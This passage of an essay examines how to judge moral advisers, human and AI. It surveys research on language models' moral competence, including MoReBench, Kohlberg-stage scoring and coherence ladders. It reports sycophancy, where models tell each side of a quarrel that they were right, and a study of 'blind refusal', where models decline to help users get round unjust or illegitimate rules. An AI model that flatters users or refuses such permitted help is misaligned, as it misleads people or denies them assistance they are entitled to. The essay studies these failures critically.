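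3. **Change under uncontroversially relevant changes.** If Marek has decided he doesn't want the van and has told Dan to sell it to anyone he likes, Frances should say that Dan is free to sell. If she still insists on the promise, she is reacting to the word and ignoring what promises are for. Dan shouldn't use a change whose relevance people dispute, such as making Marek rich.
4. **Judgements that fit together.** Last year, Frances told her nephew that a firm had done nothing wrong when it withdrew a spoken job offer after he had resigned from his old job. Dan asks how that fits with her advice about the van. She could point to a real difference between the cases or admit that she was wrong about one of them, and either would be a good answer.
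5. **Fair statement of the opposing case.** Frances should be able to explain why a decent person might sell to the stranger. Dan needs the extra £1,500, he could compensate Marek for his trouble, and Marek could find another van. Someone who holds that view should recognise it in her account.
6. **Willingness to disappoint the audience.** Dan plainly hopes to hear that he can take the money, so it is to Frances's credit that she says no. It would be less to her credit if she were known for her sternness and enjoyed it. Dan can find out more by having Marek, who hopes for the opposite answer, ask her too.

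Dan needs some moral views to run these tests. He has to assume that Marek's birthplace doesn't matter and that Marek can release him from the promise. But he doesn't have to assume that Frances is right about the van.

Failing a test is usually more informative than passing it. Suppose Frances answers fifty yes-or-no questions twice, in different words, and contradicts herself on ten of them. As with the two professors, one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least ten of her hundred answers are wrong. If she never contradicts herself, her answers could still be all right or all wrong.

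Lazar gives a reason to value the fourth test in particular. He says language models can easily justify either side of a single question, but if their judgements also have to cohere, there is more reason to think the justifications reflect what drives those judgements. The same is true of people. Someone can easily find a principle to defend one verdict, but will find it harder to defend every verdict from the past year with the same set of principles unless she was using them.

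### The coherent fanatic

The tests are better at exposing people who change their judgements to suit the listener than people who are consistently wrong. Suppose Dan also consults Colin, who tells people what they want to hear, and Victor, who thinks people owe nothing to anyone born abroad. Both tell him to take the money, Colin because Dan wants it and Victor because Marek is from Kraków.

| Test | Colin, who flatters | Victor, who is a fanatic |
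|---|---|---|
| Same case, same answer | Fails if the second person to ask hopes for a different answer | Passes |
| No change under irrelevant changes | Fails when the wording reveals what the person hopes for | Fails only if birthplace is irrelevant |
| Change under relevant changes | Often fails | Passes when the buyer is British |
| Judgements that fit together | Fails | Passes, and says that foreigners owe him nothing either |
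| Fair statement of the opposing case | Passes | Passes if he has studied his opponents |
| Willingness to disappoint | Fails | Passes |

Victor fails only one of the six tests, and only because Dan thinks Marek's birthplace doesn't matter. A listener who shared Victor's prejudice would call the birthplace a relevant difference and pass him on all six. That listener would even admire Victor for saying unpopular things.

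Sherman discusses the philosopher David Killoren's argument that many defenders of slavery had the same facts as their opponents and held logically consistent views. Sherman thinks this is too generous to the defenders, because widespread falsehoods about race helped to support slavery in the American South. He also suggests that opponents of slavery may have had the more coherent view, if coherence means more than avoiding contradiction. But he agrees that the defenders could probably have made their position consistent if someone had pointed out the contradictions.

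A listener therefore has to hold some moral verdicts fixed, such as that slavery is wrong, and reject any judge who denies them, however well that judge does in other respects. Levy reaches a similar conclusion about experts in general. He thinks people can use criteria like Goldman's to extend their existing trust to new people and claims, but that these criteria won't reliably help someone who starts by trusting the wrong people.

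### How many fixed points are there?

People disagree about which verdicts a good judge must accept. One approach is to include whatever nearly everyone believes, but Sherman points out that this could include the view that human cloning is wrong, which large majorities of Americans endorsed in a 2014 Gallup poll. He tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with cloning, and he doesn't think the poll should make him confident of the opposite.

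Agreement across history may be a worse guide. Killoren suggests that most of the people in history whose judgement we should respect may have found slavery acceptable. Sherman replies that the world's population has grown so much since the nineteenth century that opponents of slavery may outnumber its defenders overall. He adds that the opinions that survive from earlier periods come mostly from powerful people, who were the most likely to benefit from slavery. These are reasonable points about the numbers, but it would be strange if the wrongness of slavery depended on how many people opposed it.

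Another approach is to treat every conviction that still seems clearly right after careful thought as a fixed point. Many people would then include the view that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. Singer argues that we owe as much to distant strangers as to the people close to us, so anyone who treats the view about parents as fixed has rejected his conclusion before hearing his argument. Those who want fewer fixed points can reply that some past convictions survived careful thought but were wrong.

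A short list has the opposite weakness. Victor would accept without hesitation a list that contained only the claim that it is wrong to torture people for fun. A longer list catches more fanatics but also rejects more reformers. Someone judging Bentham by the common convictions of his time would have counted his views on animals against him. Rawls treated fixed points as provisional, which allows reformers to challenge them but allows fanatics to do so too.

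Dan may not need to settle how long the list should be. He can ask Frances about a few cases that almost nobody disputes, then about some that most people he respects would agree on, and see whether including the second group changes his opinion of her. If she does well on both, he has some reason to listen to her about the van, although a judge who is reliable on easy cases can still go wrong on hard ones. If she does well only on the first group, he has to ask why she rejects the usual answers to the second, and decide for himself whether her reasons are good.

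## Why is good moral prose weak evidence about a language model?

Dan could also ask a language model whether he may sell the van to the stranger. He would probably get several clear paragraphs about promises, the car Marek sold because he trusted Dan, and what Dan might offer Marek if he backed out. If Frances had written those paragraphs, they would be some evidence that she had thought about Dan's problem, since few people write that well about a case they haven't considered. The same paragraphs from a model are weaker evidence, because its training has rewarded answers that people approve of and the text it learned from contains a great deal of good moral argument.

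### What training rewards

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how post-training could make a model morally eloquent. Raters, or models standing in for them, prefer answers that seem ethically appropriate. Answers that mention human rights, universal principles and reducing harm tend to score well, so training strengthens the link between moral questions and such language. This can happen whether or not those principles help determine the model's verdict.

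Suppose two versions of a model give Dan identical advice. The first version's advice depends on the fact that Marek is relying on the promise. The second version's advice depends on the word "promised", and it mentions Marek's car only because such remarks often accompany advice about promises. A rater will give both versions the same mark, so training will reinforce them equally. If Marek had released Dan from the promise, the second version would still treat it as binding, but this would affect training only if raters saw such a case and noticed the mistake.

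Training may still produce a model that responds to the relevant facts rather than only imitating, if responding to them is the most dependable way to earn raters' approval. It may be, because raters see many kinds of question, and a model that relies on stock phrases will sometimes give advice that they can tell is bad.

Famous cases such as Heinz's theft, the runaway train, and Julie and Mark are especially poor tests because they have all appeared in print many times, with arguments on each side. UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, claims that models have essentially memorised the whole internet, including the moral questions that experts devised for people and the commentary on the answers. That exaggerates how much text a model can reproduce, but the point about famous cases is right. Like a student who has seen the exam paper and the marking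 scheme, a model may still understand the subject, but its good answers to these cases don't show that it does.

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone goes further in IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion*, saying that what we see in models is not moral reasoning, because they generate the most plausible continuation of a prompt. But that describes the task a model learns, not how the network does it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite a model that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the model's behaviour. A model that learned only to predict moral arguments might similarly develop some representation of what the arguments are about. Freire and colleagues add that finding information inside a model doesn't show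 that the model uses it reliably or appropriately.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues argue that tests should measure moral competence (producing appropriate outputs based on the relevant considerations), not just moral performance. They say that knowing whether a model has this competence helps people predict its future behaviour, decide how far the public should trust it, and justify describing it in moral terms at all.

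The first reason is the most practical. Suppose a hospital wants a model to help allocate organs for transplant, and the model agrees with a panel of doctors on a thousand past cases. It may have responded to each patient's need and chance of survival, or to the length of the notes, because doctors in that hospital write more about patients they consider urgent. Either kind of model would do equally well on the past cases, but only the first would keep giving sensible answers if the hospital introduced a standard form for the notes.

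The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. Freire and colleagues explain that Noam Chomsky separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from her use of it on particular occasions. We often explain what people say by supposing that they have the underlying competence, but a model's successful moral answers don't justify inferring that it has moral competence. Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to finding out whether it does.

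The first is the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) states more exactly that nothing about how language models are built guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the same structure as the reasoning in the answer. An answer might list Marek's car, the handshake and the extra £1,500, and then conclude that Dan should keep his promise, even though the model would have reached the same conclusion without any of those facts.

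Haas and colleagues recommend using both confirmatory tests and adversarial ones, which are designed to make imitation fail. An adversarial test can use cases that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. According to UAB Reporter, one of their examples involves artificial insemination and an unusual family relationship. Moore and Gottlieb give a similar pair of cases in *Moral evaluations*, their slides for a Stanford class on the subject. A couple want a child, but the husband is infertile and doesn't know it. In one version, his father agrees to help but insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to keep it secret. In the other, his father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents.

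In both versions, the child would be the husband's half-sibling. A model that drew mainly on what people have written about incest might condemn both. A model that responded to the deception and the lack of consent would treat them differently, and it would have less existing commentary to copy. Once an example is published, people soon write about it, and later models may learn from that commentary. Testers therefore have to keep inventing cases or keep some of them secret.

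Testers should also vary the wording and the format. Haas and colleagues describe research in which models gave substantially different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether the prompt asked for a brief open-ended reply or offered multiple choices. Wording can also affect how models act. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) found that paraphrasing a scenario could change how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. Each response might still come with a well-written justification.

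The second obstacle is moral multidimensionality. Many considerations can bear on a moral question, and their importance depends on the context. In UAB Reporter's examples, people usually disapprove of lying to one's spouse but accept it when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose writing questions with replaceable details, some relevant and some irrelevant, and seeing which details change the answer. Helen passed a test of this kind in her advice about Mr Ellis.

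Whether a detail is relevant depends on the rest of the scenario, so testers can't draw up fixed lists of relevant and irrelevant details. A surprise party might excuse lying about Saturday's plans, but not about a medical result. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A scenario with ten details that can each take two values has 2^10, or 1,024, versions. Testers have to choose which to try, so they need some moral judgement of their own.

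The third obstacle is moral pluralism. Norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, but people all over the world use the same few models. UAB Reporter says that no clever test will solve this, and that the researchers suggest a global initiative to develop tests for particular cultures. A student in Moore and Gottlieb's class asked how anyone would define a culturally acceptable range of answers, and what to do when people disagree about it. An answer can be acceptable in a culture and still be wrong, as support for slavery was among Huck Finn's neighbours.

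Freire and colleagues describe the pluralism problem differently, as one model's tendency to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. This bears more directly than the variety of human norms on what a well-written answer shows. Christian Terwiesch, who has studied ethical advice from models, told Scientific American that a model can advise from several perspectives by taking on different "personas". This is useful to somebody who wants to hear the best case for each side. But if the same model can defend selling the van equally well, its defence of keeping the promise is weak evidence of how it would decide if Dan left the sale to it.

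Another of Moore and Gottlieb's students asked whether people could prove their own competence by these standards. The question is fair, because people's explanations can also fail to match what produced their verdicts. But people have long experience of how other people's words relate to their judgements. A person who can explain clearly why promises matter, for example, will rarely change her mind because someone has rephrased the question. People have much less experience with models, whose abilities can combine in unfamiliar ways.

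Some philosophers reserve "competence" for beings that care about others and can take responsibility for what they do. Freire and colleagues say current models lack competence in this strong sense. Haas and colleagues use a more modest definition, under which a model could be competent without caring about anyone, provided that the relevant considerations produced its outputs. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, doesn't believe current systems meet even this definition, but he thinks future ones might.

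### Readers who prefer a model's advice

If readers rate a model's moral explanations above a human's, that might seem to be evidence of competence. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. In the original Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. In this version, participants first judged which moral explanations were better, and only then who had written them.

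Researchers gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each pair about why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke only a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. One passage in each pair came from GPT-4, a leading model at the time. The other came from a philosophy student, and the researchers had picked the best passages from a group of 68 students. On the robbery, GPT-4 wrote about the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, while the student wrote about a hard-working person losing money to somebody's addiction.

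Participants weren't told that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', though not more compassionate. The median participant agreed with GPT-4 in two more pairs than with the students. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80 per cent of participants identified it more than half the time. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's passages by their quality, as well as by their length and choice of words.

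The study's design matters more here than GPT-4's age. Almost everyone already believes that armed robbery is wrong, so readers were largely comparing two explanations of something they already believed. Each participant also saw only one version of each case, so they couldn't tell whether GPT-4's answer would have changed if the relevant facts had. Aharoni and colleagues treat their result as a reason to worry that people may accept harmful moral guidance uncritically.

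Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) chose a stronger human competitor in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They compared advice from GPT-4o, a later model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. American readers rated the model's advice slightly higher, including for thoughtfulness and correctness.

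Readers may prefer a model's moral advice because they like the way it is written. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a 2023 pilot study that tried to remove this influence. People with experience of ethical decisions compared the usefulness of Appiah's and GPT-4's advice on twenty dilemmas from Appiah's column. Before asking GPT-4 for advice, the researchers gave it one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style. This made the comparison of content fairer. It also illustrates the facsimile problem, because if a model can pick up a moral philosopher's style from a single reply, that style is not evidence that the model has a philosopher's judgement.

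These ratings are still useful for some purposes. If an answer reminds Dan that Marek has already sold his car, Dan can see for himself that this matters, however the answer was produced. Readers can also notice bad arguments. But when they rate an answer as "correct" on a question they need help with, they face the credentials problem.

Approval can also depend on things that have nothing to do with the advice. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 participants read answers to moral and non-moral dilemmas, written by people or by two models older than GPT-4. Participants identified the source correctly more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time. They were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Typing errors, length and the use of "I" influenced both their guesses and their agreement. The bias against AI would make readers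 underrate a good answer, so their ratings can be too low as well as too high.

### Taking the user's side

People who ask a chat assistant about their own quarrels often hope to hear that they were right, whereas readers of an advice column usually have nothing to gain from the verdict. An assistant that tells its users they were right may earn their approval. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what its user seems to want to hear, is therefore a particular danger on moral questions.

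Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessively protecting a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the value people get from their image of themselves. A model can do this by confirming a flattering self-image or by avoiding anything that might threaten it, even when the user has said nothing false. For example, if a man accurately describes reading his wife's messages, the model may praise his honesty and never mention her privacy.

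Some of their material comes from a Reddit forum called Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the writer was at fault. As *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains, Cheng and colleagues measure four things:

- validation, or affirming the user's feelings or behaviour
- indirectness, or softening criticism and guidance
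- framing, or accepting the user's description of the situation
- moral sycophancy, or taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is

For the last of these, they presented the same conflict from each side and found that models often told both people they had done nothing wrong. Dan could run the same check by asking about the sale as himself and then, in a new conversation, as Marek. If the model tells Dan that he is entitled to the better price and tells Marek that Dan has treated him badly, at least one verdict depended on who was asking. Either reply might look thoughtful to someone who saw only that one.

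The check works only if both accounts contain the same relevant facts. If Dan leaves out that Marek has sold his car, the model has good reason to judge the two accounts differently. In some conflicts nobody did wrong, so a model can be consistent when it tells both people that they aren't to blame, but it usually isn't consistent if it tells each of them that the other is to blame.

Cheng and colleagues' other three measures are weaker evidence of bad judgement. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test of sycophancy over longer conversations, objects that they count warmth as sycophancy. The validation score records whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, but a doctor can acknowledge a patient's fear and still tell him that he has to stop drinking. *FIGS* also tested deliberately cold replies, written to pass all three measures by scoring low on them. They passed, but most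 failed *FIGS*'s own measure of appropriate validation. *FIGS* accepts that presenting both sides of a conflict is a more direct test of whether a model's support depends on who the user is.

If a model supports its user nearly as often when he is wrong as when he is right, its support is little evidence that he is right. Its criticism would be more informative if it criticised him mainly when he was wrong.

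A model can agree with a user's values without being sycophantic. Someone who wants help organising a street party doesn't need an assistant to question the value of community. IBM Think reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed more than 300,000 conversations in which Claude had expressed values. Claude often repeated the user's own values, such as authenticity or personal growth, and strongly resisted a request in only about 3 per cent of conversations. Because a model can repeat a user's values for good reasons or bad ones, repetition alone is no evidence that the model has considered them.

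### Kasat and colleagues on "moral ventriloquism"

Kasat and colleagues tried to show more directly that models have learned the language of moral reasoning without the reasoning. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including Heinz's theft and the runaway train. They posed each dilemma in three ways: as a direct question, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, or with a request to answer as a moral philosopher. Other models classified more than 600 responses by Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

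Kohlberg classified people by the kind of reason they gave. The table compares the results with the paper's approximate figures for people. The examples are simplified reasons that someone might give about Heinz.

| Stage | Example of a reason | Models' responses | Typical human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He would go to prison | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | He needs his wife | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | A good husband would do it | 3% | 15% |
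| 4 | The law forbids theft | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Property laws should serve everyone's basic rights | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Any person's life matters more than property | 31% | 5% |

The models gave responses at the two highest stages 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people. Their average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the runaway train. How the models were asked made no statistically significant difference, and the largest models scored only a little higher than the smallest. Kasat and colleagues explain these results as "moral ventriloquism", meaning that post-training has given models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it.

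The results support the claim about rhetoric and show why good moral prose can't help anyone choose between models. If nearly all models write at the highest stages about nearly everything, such writing doesn't distinguish them, just as the remark about dignity didn't help Joan tell trackers from displayers, because she heard it from both.

The claim that reasoning is missing is much harder to support this way. Kasat and colleagues expected a model that really reasoned to show a human-like mixture of stages and to vary more between dilemmas. But there is no obvious reason why a system that learned from philosophy papers should develop as a child does, or why good reasoning should resemble the average adult's. A thoughtful person might also appeal to rights in all six dilemmas, and conclude that Heinz may steal the drug but that someone else must keep a promise. A stage score would not reflect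 the difference between those verdicts.

Kasat and colleagues say that a system which gives identical outputs to different problems isn't reasoning about them. That may be true, but they found similar stage scores, which very different outputs can share. They also report a consistency statistic above 0.90 for every model. As described in their appendix, this statistic isn't affected by changes that are the same for all the models, so it could have been just as high if every model had scored half a stage higher on the runaway train problem.

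Psychologists also dispute Kohlberg's stages, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. The top stages resemble what post-training rewards, so models may score highly because the scale and the training favour the same words. The models that classified the responses had similar training. As a partial check, Kasat and colleagues include a model specialised for programming. They say it had less moral training and lower stage scores than its general-purpose counterparts, but their own list gives it an average of 5.33, compared with 5.00 for the general-purpose model closest in size.

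The paper also reports inconsistent values for how far the models differ from people. It measures this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which on the usual scale runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. One figure gives a range of roughly 0.20 to 0.76 across the models, while another shows every model above 0.60, with an average of 0.71. Calculating the divergence from the combined percentages in the table gives about 0.36, but this doesn't show which figure is correct, because the average for individual models can be higher than the value for all of them together. The 86 per cent doesn't depend on this measure.

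The paper's finding of "moral decoupling" bears most directly on competence. Some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4. If a model's reasons supported one choice and it made another, those reasons could hardly have produced its choice. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same choice at any stage. Someone might think Heinz should steal the drug because he needs his wife or because life matters more than property. A high-stage justification for a choice considered typical of a lower stage is therefore not necessarily a contradiction.

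Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for ventriloquism is correlational, and that establishing it would require looking inside the models. They also suggest a better behavioural test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive moral language favours the wrong action. For example, a patient might speak movingly about her dignity when asking a hospital clerk to move her up the waiting list, although the people ahead of her are just as ill and have waited longer. A model that followed the rhetoric would tend to move her up. In a matching case, she is more ill than the people ahead of her but asks in one flat sentence, and the same model might leave her where she is.

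## What do tests of moral reasoning in language models show?

Most tests of moral reasoning in language models check whether a model reaches the same verdicts as people. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' moral judgement. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers. Only 27 assessed how good a model's reasoning was. None investigated whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

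A model whose moral verdicts match people's may only be good at predicting what people will say. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, draw a comparison with mathematics, where a program that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. Unlike mathematics, ethics has no agreed answers to mark against, so Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. They want it to give acceptable verdicts and adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. Lazar also asks for the first two elsewhere.

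Snoswell and colleagues also object to the test cases. Someone writing a test question about the warehouse might say that a manager stole twenty minutes' pay from every worker on every shift. The word "stole" almost gives the answer, and the writer has already left out the hundreds of facts that don't matter. Nadia, by contrast, had to find the missing minutes in three months of time sheets. Nearly all the papers used tidy cases like the test question, and they think the person who writes such a case has already done 99 per cent of the model's work.

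### Picking out the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much the tidiness helps. Six models read short cases and, for each one, listed the morally relevant facts, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a judgement and said what further information would help. People without training in philosophy answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared answers in pairs, without knowing who had written them, and judged which was better on each task.

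The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. The second used 12 new cases, with morally loaded words removed and relevant facts mixed with irrelevant detail. The table converts the researchers' estimates for the first task into the chance that a judge would prefer the model's list of relevant facts to the human list.

| Model | Published cases | New, noisier cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
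| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did clearly worse than people on any task with the published cases. With the new cases, three models did worse than people at finding the relevant facts, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. The models and the people did about equally well at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

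The changes are modest and half the models were still level with people, although Kilov and colleagues call the result a striking reversal. The models could not have seen the new cases in training, and the relevant facts were harder to spot than in the old ones. Either difference could explain the drop. There is also reason to be cautious about the judges, who didn't rate professional philosophers' answers clearly above other people's in the second experiment. Philosophers may be no better at this than anyone else, or the judges may have been unable to recognise a better answer.

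Lazar describes a later and much larger test, in which irrelevant material had little effect. His group generated more than 4,000 cases, kept the best 1,000 and asked models to list the morally relevant facts in each. The group then added irrelevant detail, put the case inside a longer chat, or inserted material designed to distract. The models still listed largely the same facts, and Lazar concludes that they "see right through the noise". He doesn't name the models, but he says that noise badly confused a very small one.

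This is better evidence about noise than 12 cases, and the models were presumably newer. But the test compares each model's list with its own earlier list, so a model that overlooked the same important fact both times would do well. Lazar acknowledges that the measure is far from perfect and may not be hard enough to separate good models from very good ones. He also thinks that anyone who has summarised a real situation in 500 words has already done most of the work of assessing it. His group has labelled 190 first-person video clips to test models on something closer to what a person would see, though he says it is too early to say definitely how well models judge them.

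### Marking the reasoning

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues tried to score the reasoning itself in MoReBench (2025), a collection of 1,000 dilemmas. For each dilemma, a philosopher wrote a rubric of roughly 10 to 30 criteria, weighted by importance. The model being tested writes a moral analysis of the dilemma, and another language model decides whether the analysis meets each criterion.

A simplified rubric for the case of Dan's van might have three criteria. An answer would get 3 points for noticing that Marek sold his car because he trusted Dan, 2 for considering how much Dan needs the money, and 1 for suggesting that Dan talk to Marek first. An answer that met the first two criteria would score 5 out of 6, or 83 per cent.

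The best models scored only about 70 to 75 per cent. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature summary from Lazar's own research group, reports that models averaged 77.5 per cent on criteria about avoiding harm but 41.5 per cent on criteria about logical reasoning. It concludes that models have learned to write inoffensive answers without the reasoning to support them.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that nobody knows what a score of 70 per cent means here, because no philosopher's essay has been marked the same way. The models wrote essays, while the philosophers wrote the rubrics used to mark them. An essay may leave out a consideration its writer knew about, because good essays are selective. So Zhu and Lazar had models write their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and the same marking model checked how much of each philosopher's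 rubric they had captured.

| Model | Share of the human rubric captured by the model's rubric | Score of the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The top three are frontier models, the most capable of their time. Their rubrics captured far more than their essays did, so these models could identify more than their essays showed. Zhu and Lazar take this as strong evidence that models can find the relevant facts and see why they matter.

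The other four rows make that conclusion less secure. They cover small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and two of these captured more of the philosopher's points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have most of the moral knowledge the task requires, but the task may also be easy for any fluent writer. The measure counts how many of the philosopher's points appear in the model's list and doesn't penalise extra ones, so a long list of common moral considerations, such as consent, honesty and harm to third parties, would capture many of them. One check would be to score a rubric that the model had written for a different dilemma. If that still captured 60 or 70 per cent of the points, most of the 89 per cent would depend little on the details of the case.

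On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, 11 models listed 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed, and missed 2,542 that the philosophers had listed. But the largest group of the models' extra points was about handling a dilemma well, for example by giving practical steps or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers had slightly more points of their own about the consequences of the choice, where the details of a case matter most (917 against 878).

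Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were badly written. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe something most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the 500 public dilemmas against that rule. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rewrote 44 per cent of them, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

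Scores are bound to rise when criteria become more general, so the size of the increase doesn't show how well the models reason. Some of the original criteria were demanding for a good reason. Zhu and Lazar mention ones that required an answer both to identify a consideration and to explain how it affected the overall reasoning, which is the difference between using a fact and mentioning it. And the rewritten criteria hardly distinguish between models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 per cent on them, and Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0. (The original criteria did little better, with 73.0 against 69.7.)

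MINT Lab and Lazar have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. MINT Lab concludes that models have learned what defensible conclusions sound like without the processes that lead people to them. Lazar now thinks that reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". Zhu and Lazar have undermined the sceptical reading of MoReBench, because a low score against its rubrics doesn't show that a model failed to recognise the considerations it left out. But they don't show that models weigh those considerations well, and they say their results leave open whether a model reaches its judgements for the right sort of reasons. A rubric for a single case can't settle that, because it can't show what the model would have concluded if the case had been different.

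### Irrelevant feelings and familiar biases

Tests that change irrelevant details of a case have been less encouraging. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even when the right answer was fairly clear. For example, a user might mention that her dog has just died before asking whether Dan may sell the van. Her grief should affect how an adviser talks to her, but it has nothing to do with Dan's promise.

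Lazar's large test took its distracting material from Shaw and colleagues, but the models still listed much the same relevant facts. This may be compatible with Shaw and colleagues' results. A model could list Marek's car and the handshake in both conversations but reach a different verdict in one because the sad story changed how much weight it gave them. Comparing only the lists would not reveal that change.

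Zhu and Lazar also cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who reported that language models show amplified cognitive biases in their moral decisions. Some bias is expected in a system that learned from human writing, and even professional philosophers' verdicts depend partly on the order in which they read cases. Amplified bias is more worrying because a person who consults a model to correct her own biases may come away with stronger ones.

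The wording of a question also affects models' answers. In a study that MINT Lab describes, 20 models answered 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. They strongly preferred some values to others, choosing truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time. But the leading models gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a dilemma only 60 to 80 per cent of the time. A model that firmly defended honesty to a user might therefore have answered differently if she had rephrased the question.

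### A ladder for testing coherence

A model's judgements about different cases can also be inconsistent with each other. *Incoherent Values?*, by Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, tests this by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The researchers write seven versions of one outcome, each plainly better than the last, and compare each version with an unrelated outcome 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

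Suppose the ladder is about a flood barrier that protects more and more homes, and the unrelated outcome is that the town museum stays open for another year. A model might choose as follows. (These numbers are invented.)

| Homes protected | Times the model chose the barrier, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 50 | 9 |
| 100 | 13 |
| 200 | 10 |
| 500 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 19 |

The model chose the barrier less often when it protected 200 homes than when it protected 100. This is inconsistent however many homes a museum is worth, so the method needs no answer key beyond the assumption that protecting more homes is better. Models share that assumption. When asked about the rungs directly, they gave answers that matched the expected order about 97 per cent of the time.

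The researchers built 100 ladders and compared each with 30 other outcomes. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, while GLM 4.5 Base, a model without post-training, scored 10 per cent. Lazar describes the score as the proportion of cases in which the order was violated, but he treats higher scores as better, so the figures are presumably the proportion of cases without a violation.

That still leaves at least a fifth of cases in which a model's choices were inconsistent. Some of this may be chance. If a model's true rate of choosing the barrier were 60 per cent on two neighbouring rungs, it would choose the barrier at least three fewer times on the higher rung about one time in five. A score that counted every drop would therefore partly measure chance.

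Lazar noticed that models were more coherent about subjects close to those in their safety training. He suggests that post-training gives a model a stable character that may not extend to unfamiliar subjects. His group has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model's good answers to common questions would be poor evidence that it answers unusual ones well, and those are the questions on which users are most likely to need advice.

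### Rules that don't deserve obedience

A good moral judge also has to recognise when a rule doesn't apply or shouldn't be obeyed. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were fair, for comparison. In the other cases, the body that made the rule had no right to make it, the rule was unjust or pointless, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. For example, one user wanted to get round a housing policy that discriminated against families, and another was a journalist facing an authoritarian government's censors.

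A model wrote the cases, and automated checks removed any where a reasonable person might defend the rule or where the method of evading it, such as forgery, was a separate reason to refuse. The researchers then gave the requests to 18 versions of models from seven families: Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4, Qwen 3.5, GLM 5 and Nemotron 3. GPT-5.4 classified the responses.

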